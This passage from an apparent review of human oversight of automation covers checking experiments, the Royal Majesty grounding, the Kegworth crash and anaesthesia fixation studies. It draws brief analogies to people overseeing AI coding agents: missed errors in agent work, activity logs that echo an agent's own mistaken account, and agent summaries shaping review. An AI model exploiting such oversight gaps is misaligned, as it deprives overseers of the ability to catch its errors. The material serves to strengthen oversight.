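The rational account doesn't fit other parts of the data well. People in the constant group gained nothing measurable by ignoring the meters. They also responded much the same way whether the automation missed seven faults per block or two, although the square-root rule would have had them look nearly twice as often at seven. The deadline could have made the best strategy the same in both cases only if that strategy was to look every ten seconds, and people who did so would have caught far more than a third of the faults.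 Still, the researchers recorded key presses rather than where people looked, so Moray and Inagaki's objection holds to that extent, and answering it required a record of where people looked.

### Checking the advice and following it anyway

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulated control room in which readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. The computer can log every reading a person opens and compare the list with what the person needed to see. This comparison provides the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for, and it doesn't depend on whether the person got the right answer.

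The operator looks after a space capsule's life-support system, which controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. It usually runs by itself. When something breaks, an alarm comes on, and the operator has to find out which of nine faults has occurred and order the right repair. An automated aid proposes a diagnosis. The operator can verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. In the hardest cases, the operator also has to change a setting and watch what happens.

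In two 2008 studies led by Bahner, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. This looked like ordinary complacency, in which people accept advice because they have not checked it.

For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students for a day and then put them in four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three each had a different aid: one gave only a diagnosis, one also listed what to do, and one carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

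The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. In the second, third and fourth blocks, the aid diagnosed all six correctly, but it misdiagnosed a seventh fault near the end of the fourth block. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 working by hand diagnosed the fault correctly. The level of automation had affected understanding in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, but here it made no significant difference to how many students made the mistake (six, seven and five in the three aided groups).

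The students with an aid kept checking, and opened 93.5% of the readings they needed over the three blocks. They saved effort mainly by dropping readings that were useful but unnecessary, which seems sensible. The only clear sign of neglect was in the hardest cases, where students with the most automated aid tended to skip the step of changing a setting.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened a necessary reading, but the other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

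Even so, students did better with the aid than without it. Those using the aid identified about 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. If these rates held, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better alone. This estimate treats every fault as equally serious, but an organisation that brings in a human checker is usually worried about the few faults that are more serious than the rest.

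### What people remembered seeing

The 11 students might have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid, or they might have looked at the numbers without taking them in. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. It ended with a kind of freeze probe. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another.

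Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew all the contradictory facts and still followed the advice, and could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had similar trouble remembering their readings.

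Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing, and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something directly in front of them because their attention is elsewhere. Pilots in a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens similarly looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's mode and still made errors that suggested they did not know the mode. Programmers reviewing a coding agent's work in 2026 also missed errors in this way.

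The evidence that students did not notice the low nitrogen flow comes from very few people. They were also questioned only after the decision, so a student might have briefly registered the low flow, dismissed it as a misreading, and then remembered the value that made sense. That student would give the same answer as one who had never taken in the number. The longer times in the first experiment suggest inattention, since noticing a conflict and explaining it away should take at least a little extra time, but they can't rule out the other explanation in every case.

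Either way, these students looked diligent in the click log. An interface that records which parts of an activity log an overseer has opened would have the same problem. It would show that the overseer hadn't checked the unopened parts, but not whether they had checked the rest.

### Letting people see the system fail

The second experiment also tested a remedy. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, before the run of correct ones. For all students, the final wrong diagnosis came after either five or 20 correct ones. Each of the four combinations had 22 students.

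| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 followed it |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 followed it |

Overall, 20.4% of the students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed its wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Bahner and colleagues had already found that people who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more carefully. Everyone in these studies had heard that the aid could be wrong, but hearing this had much less effect than seeing it fail.

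One reason may be that a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An aid that is wrong one time in ten will give 20 correct diagnoses in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A person who has seen only those 20 can easily assume the risk of error is close to zero, and under the checking rule above, they would then hardly check at all. A deliberate failure in training gives them a reason to estimate a higher risk.

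Students' ratings of the aid suggest that an early failure also left them with a habit of checking that no longer depended on how much they trusted it. Their trust dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. If they had only been updating an estimate of the risk, they should have checked less as their trust returned, but they kept opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students.

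We don't know how long such a habit lasts. The experimental sessions took hours, while people in real jobs work with the same system for months or years. Two students made the mistake despite an early failure, and both were in the group that then saw 20 correct diagnoses. That could mean the lesson fades, but two people are too few to tell. The whole experiment had only 11 errors, so even the main comparison would have changed noticeably if a few students had acted differently. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Bahner's experiments found an effect in the same direction.

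### Attention as the common cause

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of work together in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had tended to treat complacency as a failure to monitor and automation bias as a bad decision about whose advice to take. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. A person with several tasks moves attention away from the one a machine appears to be handling. If the machine watches meters, the person fails to notice the problems it misses. If it offers advice, the person skips the readings or, as the Berlin group later showed, opens them without much thought.

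Every time someone checks less and nothing bad happens, checking less looks a little safer. Manzey and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop and contrast it with the loop that starts when the system visibly fails, which is much stronger but operates far less often. The same loop can develop without automation. Aerossurance cites a near miss on a British railway line in 2015. The track workers had walked back from their work site that day without incident while trains were still running, so after lunch they assumed they could do it again.

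According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and ordinary practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, so adding another reviewer does not reliably prevent it. In one study of experts, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots in simulated icing an aid that identified whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but did worse than without it when it was wrong, often following its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The effect was stronger if the aid also recommended what to do.

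The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with this. Experiencing an early failure reduced the bias, but two of the 44 students who had experienced one still followed the wrong advice. Verbal warnings were not enough either, since 18 of 42 students who had received an explicit one made the same mistake.

A different approach is to give the work back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two versions, one that followed a plan made in advance and one that responded to how well the person was doing. Both improved monitoring. Alternating control did little for awareness in Kaber's experiment, so periods of manual work may improve how closely people watch a system more than how well they understand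 it.

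## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

The participants in these experiments had used their automation for hours or days. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the navigation equipment had worked well for three years before it failed in June 1995 without anyone noticing. The officers navigated by a wrong position for a day and a half, until the ship ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where they believed it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

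The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its investigators had the crew's sworn testimony and an automatic log of the ship's course and speed.

### How the position went wrong

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. Half an hour later, the navigator compared the positions from the ship's two receivers. One used GPS satellites, and the other used Loran-C, a system of land-based radio transmitters that is less accurate far from the coast. The two positions were within about a mile of each other.

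At 12:52, the GPS receiver lost its signal because the antenna cable was coming loose from its connector on the roof of the bridge. The signal returned briefly at 13:09, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. The cable lay where people could trip over it, and someone had painted it at least twice, but the investigators could not determine what had pulled it loose.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It estimated the ship's position from the last known one, using speed from the ship's log and heading from the gyrocompass. This method does not account for drift. An east-north-easterly wind and the current it caused were pushing the ship off course by about half a mile an hour, so the error slowly grew to 17 miles.

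The autopilot relied on the receiver to correct for drift, so it now kept the estimated position on the planned track while the ship itself drifted west. The officers at the central console watched a radar screen overlaid with a map of the route and its buoys. The map took the ship's position from the same receiver, and nothing on it changed when the receiver switched to dead reckoning. The ship was bound to appear on track because the autopilot was steering to keep the estimated position there. An activity log has the same weakness if it repeats an agent's own mistaken account.

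### A mode change that nobody noticed

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped like a wristwatch for about a second. It displayed DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant it had no satellite solution. It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. It also closed an electrical switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

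The crew had little chance of hearing the chirp. According to the NTSB's urgent *Safety Recommendation* (1995), the receiver was about 15 feet behind the console, on the other side of a wall. The GPS signal first failed soon after the harbour pilot had left the ship. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), who reconstruct the accident from the crew's point of view in *On Your Watch*, suggest that the bustle of departure drowned out the chirp.

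The letters stayed on the receiver's small screen for the whole voyage, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, which looked the same as before. The officers read those digits every hour to plot the ship's position on a paper chart. They all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. Lützhöft and Dekker describe the letters as available but not observable, because an officer who looked at the screen expecting a position saw one. They propose testing whether an indicator helps people see something they did not expect.

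The autopilot was not programmed to read the "invalid" marker because the two manufacturers had different expectations of how a receiver would report losing its satellite signal. The industry's data standard had no code for a satellite receiver that was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon, which made the receiver, kept the usual GPS label and changed only the marker from "valid" to "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without a signal to send blank fields, stop sending or repeat the same position. In the book chapter *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, Asaf Degani argues that a connection between two machines can hide a change of mode just as a bad display can.

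### Checks that shared a source

The autopilot also calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the receiver's position came from satellites, but after the cable came loose, both positions came from the same compass and speed log.

The receiver and the autopilot both calculated the ship's position by adding the movement measured since the last satellite position to that position. Neither calculation included drift, so both results were wrong by the same amount. They matched however far the ship drifted, and the alarm could not sound because it depended on a difference between them.

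A comparison with Loran would have detected the drift. The 200-metre limit would have been too strict, since the two receivers could differ by a mile near Bermuda even when both were working. But a two-mile limit would have triggered the alarm within about six hours, assuming a steady drift of half a mile per hour. The autopilot was already receiving Loran data, but it could use only one receiver at a time. The NTSB concluded that an automatic comparison might have prevented the grounding.

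As a manual check, the captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on the chart every hour. But they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver the autopilot used, so the chart always agreed with the radar map. The captain compared the two when he visited the bridge and found nothing wrong. Lützhöft and Dekker think the officers may have taken these visits as confirmation that the position was right.

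The officers had learned from earlier GPS faults to rely on the alarm. When the ship's superstructure or a tall building blocked the antenna, the GPS position jumped about, which the crew called "chopping". The map then moved erratically and the alarm usually sounded. The letters DR and SOL appeared too, but the officers didn't need them to notice the problem. The NTSB calls this reliance on the alarm a "primary/backup inversion", a term from earlier aviation research for relying on a backup warning instead of the main indicator. This time the position moved smoothly, so the crew saw none of the signs they associated with bad GPS data.

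### The evidence on the last evening

By 17:00 on 10 June, the ship was about 14 miles off its route, according to Degani. During the next five and a half hours, the officers had several chances to discover this from sources other than the GPS receiver. BA and BB were the first two buoys marking the shipping lanes to Boston.

| Time | Evidence | What the officers made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 and 18:00 | Position on the Loran receiver | The chief officer said it was about a mile from the GPS position |
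| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy on radar, not identified by eye | The chief officer took it for BA |
| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing |
| 20:42 to 20:46 | Fishing boats radioed a "cruise boat", giving a position | Nobody replied to them about the position, and the second officer may not have heard |
| About 21:20 | BB did not appear | The second officer thought the radar might have missed it |
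| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The chief officer's account of the Loran readings is hard to believe. He remembered the Loran position as one mile south-east of the GPS position, but the ship was many miles west of it. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran receiver and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two positions. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the distance between two sets of coordinates is difficult to judge without plotting them. Still, an error of 14 miles would have changed at least one coordinate by ten minutes of arc or more, which should have stood out to anyone comparing them.

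The buoy on the radar seemed to confirm the wrong position. It was probably AR, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-south-west of BA. By chance, the ship's position was off by about the distance between the two buoys, and in the same direction, so AR appeared on the radar where the map showed BA, at about the time the chief officer expected it. A radar echo can't identify a buoy. The chief officer could have told the two apart by their lights, because BA flashed in groups of four and AR flashed every 2.5 seconds, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy clearly. He told the captain that the ship had passed BA, but didn't tell him, or the second officer at the change of watch, that he hadn't confirmed it by eye.

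### What they missed and what they explained away

None of the officers noticed the DR and SOL letters or knew how shallow the water had become. They normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at the harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting, it could have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Being more willing to change their minds would not have helped, because they had not perceived this evidence.

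The second officer, by contrast, received contrary evidence and kept his assessment. The lookouts told him about the red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket not normally visible from the lanes. He also knew he had not seen the BB buoy, but when the captain asked, he said he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy." He used the map to dismiss evidence that could have shown the map was wrong, which is close to the "everything is O.K." form of fixation.

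Lützhöft and Dekker object to describing these signs as missed warnings, because the second officer did not experience them as warnings. Lookouts report many harmless things, and radar can miss a buoy. He had reduced the radar range from 12 miles to six, which is normal near the coast, but the shorter range kept Nantucket off the screen. The radio calls were even less help, because they did not name the ship or sound urgent, much of the conversation was in Portuguese, and the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he had not responded.

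This explains fairly well why no single sign changed his mind. It is a less convincing explanation of what he told the captain. Lützhöft and Dekker think that reporting that the ship had passed the buoy may have seemed to him the same as reporting that it had passed the buoy's position. But the captain had asked whether he had seen the buoy, and written instructions required officers to call the captain if an expected navigation mark did not appear. The NTSB concluded that he had deliberately misinformed the captain.

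The captain might have broken the fixation earlier, since he came to the situation fresh. He visited the bridge twice during the second officer's watch, but he looked at the same chart and map, and nobody told him about the lights. At about 22:20, the ship swerved and leaned to one side. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar with a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He noticed the mistake only when he used the radar, which did not depend on the GPS receiver. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond.

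### Findings and recommendations

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, defects in the bridge equipment and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It wrote that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, with no test at the end. The NTSB also suggested that years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position data seem unnecessary, which would be a case of complacency. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the supervision as well.

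The criticism of the equipment was just as specific. STN Atlas should have programmed its autopilot to recognise invalid positions, and the central console should have shown the status of important equipment. The NTSB made these recommendations for bridge systems:

- Critical alarms should keep sounding until someone silences them.
- Receivers should explicitly identify positions that come from dead reckoning.
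- The system should compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to large differences or invalid data.
- Manufacturers and operators should analyse how each component can fail and what would happen next, and repeat this when equipment changes.

The case for a continuous alarm is strongest, because the equipment detected the loss of signal at once and only the warning was inadequate. The crew's likely response to an automatic comparison with Loran is less certain, because they trusted GPS more. The NTSB inferred all these measures from the accident and did not test them with crews.

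The cruise line replaced the receiver with one that had no dead-reckoning mode and sent blank positions when it lost the satellite signal. According to the NTSB's 1995 letter, a blank position should immediately set off the autopilot's alarm. The crew would lose the useful dead-reckoning estimate, but they could no longer mistake it for a satellite position.

Critics disagreed about what the NTSB had emphasised. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* argued that the NTSB had concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic navigation. Lützhöft and Dekker thought the NTSB had cited research on how equipment shapes behaviour and then blamed the crew for not trying hard enough. The first criticism is overstated, because several of the NTSB's conclusions concern the officers' failure to check their position and keep a proper watch. The second is stronger,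 because listing what the officers should have done doesn't explain why they acted as they did.

Lützhöft and Dekker also doubted that a clearer mode label would be enough, because the officers would still have had to work out what dead reckoning meant for the ship. They wanted displays that draw attention to changes, help people anticipate what comes next and make abnormal patterns easy to see. One possibility would be a circle around the ship's symbol that grew with the possible drift and, after 30 hours, would have covered the shoals.

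The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, has adopted standards that address some of these problems. *Adoption of new amended performance standards* requires a documented failure analysis for integrated bridge systems, and *Performance standards for integrated navigation systems (INS)* requires navigation systems to evaluate inputs from several sources. But *Spectrum of Liability* (2026) describes how ships still distribute one position to many displays and may fall back on dead reckoning when satellite navigation fails. Military mariners interviewed for *Batten the Hatches* (2026) mentioned extra GPS receivers among their backups. A second receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the Royal Majesty's loose cable, but jamming or false satellite signals could affect both receivers.

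## Acting on a wrong diagnosis: the Kegworth air crash and simulated medical emergencies

The officers of the Royal Majesty mostly watched while their error grew, but pilots and doctors in an emergency have to act before they are sure what is wrong, and their actions change the evidence they see next. On 8 January 1989, the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down a healthy engine just as the symptoms of the damaged one happened to ease. They relied on the damaged engine for about 18 minutes, until it lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft hit an embankment of the M1 motorway near the village of Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people aboard died.

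*Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) is the official account. Trimble led the investigation for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and had data from both flight recorders. Both pilots survived and gave statements.

### Nineteen seconds

The aircraft was climbing through 28,300 feet on its way from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The airflow through the engine repeatedly broke down, which shook the aircraft and made a thudding noise. Blades rubbed against their seals, and the air conditioning carried a smell of burning into the cockpit, but no fire warning sounded.

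The commander took over the controls, switched off the autopilot and asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer said, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the commander told him to throttle back the right engine, though its readings had been steady throughout.

Nobody could establish why the first officer chose the right-hand engine, because he could not remember what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that he may have found the readings hard to interpret, or looked at them during a six-second lull when the left-hand engine was fairly stable. He had also been flying the aircraft until then, so the engine instruments had not been his main concern.

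The commander's stated reason was that he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he believed the cabin's air came mostly from the right engine. That inference might have been fair in other aircraft he had flown, but in this one the left engine also supplied air to the cabin. He also didn't learn until later that there had been smoke in the cabin. Trimble doubted that the commander had worked all this out in so few seconds, and thought it more likely that he had accepted the first officer's answer.

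### The symptoms eased

The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the first officer closing the right throttle, but the cause was a change in the left engine. An autothrottle had been adjusting the power of both engines for the climb. The crew disconnected it just before closing the right throttle, when it had set the left throttle slightly lower than usual in response to the left engine's erratic speed. The left throttle stayed at that lower setting, which let the damaged engine run smoothly enough for the shuddering to end.

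Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) analyse this coincidence in *When Mental Models Go Wrong*. An operator who acts and then sees the expected result tends to assume the action caused it, and becomes more confident in the mental model behind the action, even if the two events merely happened together and the model is wrong. Trimble also thought the accident would probably not have happened if the left engine had kept shuddering.

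It was reasonable to try closing one throttle. According to Trimble, if the instruments gave no clear answer, the crew should have reduced power on each engine in turn to find the source of the vibration. They stopped after the first engine. If they had opened the right throttle again, the shuddering would probably not have returned, giving them reason to doubt their diagnosis.

The commander ordered the shutdown 43 seconds after the vibration began. He then delayed it to see what would happen, and radio calls delayed it further. The first officer cut the fuel to the right engine at two minutes and seven seconds. The commander later said that the smell and smoke then cleared, and that this convinced him he had been right.

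Closing the throttle had also removed some of the evidence. While both engines were at climb power, their readings should have matched, so the pilots could compare them. Once one engine was throttled back, the readings were bound to differ. The left engine was running hotter than before, but this was hard to notice without a healthy engine at the same power for comparison.

### The gauge that disagreed

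The left engine's vibration gauge clearly contradicted the diagnosis. It went to the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed.

The aircraft had a new electronic display that used a small segment of light instead of the usual mechanical pointer. At the top of the scale, this segment was close to a larger digital reading of oil quantity in the same colour. No warning light signalled high vibration. The commander had flown this version of the 737 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. They had taken a one-day course on it, but the airline had no simulator with the new display, so they had never practised reading it during an engine failure.

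The pilots also had little reason to look at the gauge. Vibration gauges on older aircraft had performed so poorly that many pilots dismissed them, and the training for this aircraft did not cover how much better the new ones were. The commander's low opinion of such gauges probably came from his years on an older type of aircraft. Trimble thought the crew would probably not have made the mistake if the gauge had included a visual warning.

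Many people in the cabin had better evidence than the pilots. Passengers and three cabin attendants saw flames or sparks from the left engine. The commander then announced that the right engine had caused the smoke and he had shut it down. Some passengers were puzzled, but none of them told the cabin crew. They may have thought he had misspoken or knew something they did not. The three attendants later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

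The commander asked the senior attendant whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The attendant correctly said yes, but the answer would have been the same whichever engine had failed. If the commander had asked what people had seen outside, he could have learned which engine was damaged.

### The interrupted review

About seven minutes after the vibration began, the commander started to review the evidence. "Now what indications did we actually get," he said, and mentioned vibration and smoke. An air traffic controller interrupted with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of radio frequency, and the commander never returned to his question. The first officer began the checklist for landing on one engine, but another controller interrupted to ask for a test call to the airport fire service. The first officer had also spent two minutes trying unsuccessfully to make the flight computer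 show the landing pattern.

Trimble thought that with more time he might have realised they could have shut down the wrong engine. But even an uninterrupted review might have failed, because by then the left engine was running at low power and its vibration reading had fallen, so the instruments no longer showed much wrong. To find the mistake, the pilots would have had to recall an earlier reading, which they had never noticed, or ask the cabin crew a better question.

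The pilots had one more chance to notice their mistake at 20:20, when the commander briefly increased power to level off and the vibration reading went to its maximum again. The engine delivered the power he wanted, which must have reassured him, and neither pilot remarked on the vibration. Less than four minutes later, the left engine lost power at 900 feet, and they had too little time to restart the right one.

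Trimble's recommendations included an attention-getting signal for high vibration, joint exercises for pilots and cabin crew, and training in how to weigh evidence in unfamiliar situations. Almost every engine problem in the simulator had ended in a shutdown, so pilots had little practice at deciding whether to shut an engine down. As with the Royal Majesty, investigators inferred these measures from an accident and did not test them.

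### Who notices a misdiagnosis

Simulators let researchers see how often such errors occur and who corrects them. In 1984, David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 nuclear power station crews. According to James Reason's summary in *Human Error* (1990), the crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their misdiagnoses, which were noticed only by people from outside the crew.

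This difference makes sense. Pressing the wrong button usually produces an unintended result, but someone who has misdiagnosed the problem compares the result with what they expected from that diagnosis, so they may see no obvious mismatch.

Newcomers tend to arrive later, when there is more evidence and the current plan has had more time to fail, so the finding does not prove that a fresh mind makes the difference. To separate these effects, researchers would have to send in newcomers at different times and compare them with crew members who had just received the same information.

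### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked tube

*Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) examines how trainee anaesthetists get stuck on a diagnosis. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes the scenario and the results. Thirty-nine advanced trainees each took over the anaesthesia of a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped and staffed operating room. The mannequin represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed.

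Her oxygen level soon began to fall. Mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube, so some air got through but not enough to keep her alive. Asthma, a collapsed lung and several other causes were plausible at first, but there was evidence against each, and treating them would not produce a lasting improvement.

Rudolph recorded what the trainees said and did, then went through the video with them. The trainees fell into four groups. Those called vagabonds jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any thoroughly, and those called adaptive tested several properly. The middle three columns of the table show averages.

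| Group | Trainees | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 (5%) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 (28%) | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonds | 17 (44%) | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 (23%) | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated trainees had thought of other explanations, nearly four on average, but kept coming back to the same one. They also tended to repeat a treatment step instead of moving to the next one, which might have ruled out their diagnosis. More trainees failed by wandering between diagnoses than by fixating on one, and those who wandered considered more possibilities than the trainees who succeeded.

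Some of these differences follow from how Rudolph defined the groups. A trainee who returned to one diagnosis ten times was likely to count as fixated for that reason. But the definitions did not guarantee the outcomes, since two of the nine adaptive trainees failed to solve the problem. The percentages also apply only to this scenario, which had many plausible wrong answers. More trainees might have fixated in a case with one obvious wrong answer.

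### A model of commitment and doubt

Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, built a computer model of how these different patterns could arise. The simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis, whose plausibility starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one rival diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues explain the three processes that then run side by side:

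1. **Acting.** The doctor works through the tests and treatments for the leading diagnosis. Each step takes time and produces new cues, which support the diagnosis if it is right and count against it if it is wrong.
2. **Interpreting.** The doctor uses the cues to update the plausibility of the leading diagnosis. The more plausible it already seems, the less weight new cues receive. At first there are few cues, so even a wrong diagnosis gains plausibility while the doctor pursues it.
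3. **Cultivating alternatives.** The rival gains plausibility while the problem remains unsolved, though more slowly if the leading diagnosis seems very plausible. If the rival catches up, it becomes the leading diagnosis. The doctor then starts again with the first step for that diagnosis, and a new rival begins to develop.

The slides *Doing System Dynamics Collaboratively w/Social Scientists*, by Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, give the formula for the weight of new cues:

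weight = (1 − *P*)^*e*

Here *P* is the plausibility of the leading diagnosis, and *e* sets how strongly existing belief reduces the weight of new cues. When *P* is 0.9, new cues receive a tenth of their full weight if *e* is 1 and about seven-tenths if *e* is 0.15.

In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right. With *e* at 1, the doctor never gave up the first diagnosis. At 0.15, the doctor quickly dropped the three wrong diagnoses but then dropped the right one too, because the confirming steps took time and another diagnosis came to seem more plausible before enough results were in. At a value in between, the doctor rejected the wrong diagnoses and kept the right one.

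Too little commitment can therefore be as harmful as too much, because a doctor has to believe in a diagnosis for long enough to test it. Working faster can make up for weak commitment, because the results arrive before the doctor switches to another diagnosis. When Morrison and colleagues varied the time needed for the steps from one minute to 16, the faster simulated doctors kept the correct diagnosis and the slower ones abandoned it. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) describes an earlier version of the model, which also had critical moments after which improving one of the three processes could no longer make up for weaknesses in the others.

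These mechanisms can produce the four patterns in the model, but they may not be what produced them in the trainees. The researchers designed the model with the 39 trainees in mind, so its agreement with the trainees' behaviour is not an independent test. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that generating alternatives more slowly would also produce fixation, and that there is too little data to choose between the explanations.

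Kegworth also breaks one of the model's assumptions. The simulated doctor always gets contrary evidence from acting on a wrong diagnosis, but the pilots got what looked like confirmation. They acted quickly and confidently, which is the model's remedy for someone who wavers too much. That remedy is safer when the action is a test that can easily be reversed. Checking whether a suction tube will pass through the breathing tube does little harm even if the diagnosis is wrong, but shutting down an engine removes the backup. Likewise, asking a coding agent to rerun a test is less risky than letting it delete a database.

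### How much evidence is enough?

Underweighting evidence delays a change of mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator thinks a diagnosis is nine times as likely as its only rival, or odds of 9 to 1. The operator then sees several independent signs, each three times as likely under the rival diagnosis as under the first. An operator who gives each sign full weight divides the odds by three each time and reaches even odds after two signs, while one who gives them less weight needs more.

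A second operator gives each sign half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, so each sign divides the odds by √3 (about 1.73) and the odds become even after four signs. A third operator uses the model's weighting formula, with *e* set to 1 and *P* set to the current probability of the diagnosis.

| Contrary signs so far | Full weight | Half weight | Weight that falls with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
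| 0 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 2 | Even | 3 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | Even | 5.4 to 1 |

The third operator needs 11 signs before the rival explanation becomes more likely. All of these operators give the evidence some weight and would eventually change their minds, but in an emergency the signs they need may come too late or not at all.

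The same arithmetic helps explain the Kegworth crew's confidence. Suppose the shuddering was 100 times more likely to stop at that moment if the right engine was the damaged one. Even someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would then need more than four contrary signs of the strength assumed here to cancel out that coincidence. The pilots' reasoning after the shuddering stopped may have been fairly sound. Their clearer mistake was to start acting before they had read the instruments.

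An operator also does not need to wait for even odds before checking the diagnosis. At 3 to 1 in its favor, the diagnosis still has a one in four chance of being wrong, which is far too high for an action that nobody can undo.

### Getting a second opinion

Outsiders caught the misdiagnoses in Woods's simulations, so bringing in another person is an obvious remedy. In simulated crises, experienced anaesthetists who called for help also tended to perform better. However, better anaesthetists may be more willing to call, so this does not show how much the help itself contributed.

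The second person also needs some independence from the first. At Kegworth, the commander probably relied on the first officer's answer instead of reading the instruments himself, so the two pilots' agreement added little evidence, much like the match between the Royal Majesty's chart and map.

Helpers in an operating room can also adopt a colleague's assumption. The slides by Morrison and colleagues include an extract in which a trainee, Dr Plummer, tells a helper that the patient has a history of asthma. The helper listens to the patient's chest and then, already assuming an asthma-like problem, asks whether she has had any inhalers. When the surgeon asks about the diagnosis, Dr Plummer says it is probably bronchospasm, a narrowing of the airways. Dr Plummer adds that the patient is "just starting to turn the corner", although her oxygen saturation has fallen from 89% to 88%.

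It is probably better to show the newcomer the patient and the readings before mentioning the diagnosis. An overseer could similarly ask a colleague to look at the state of a project before reading the AI agent's summary. This suggestion follows from how the helpers behaved, but neither set of simulations compared newcomers who had heard the diagnosis with those who had not.

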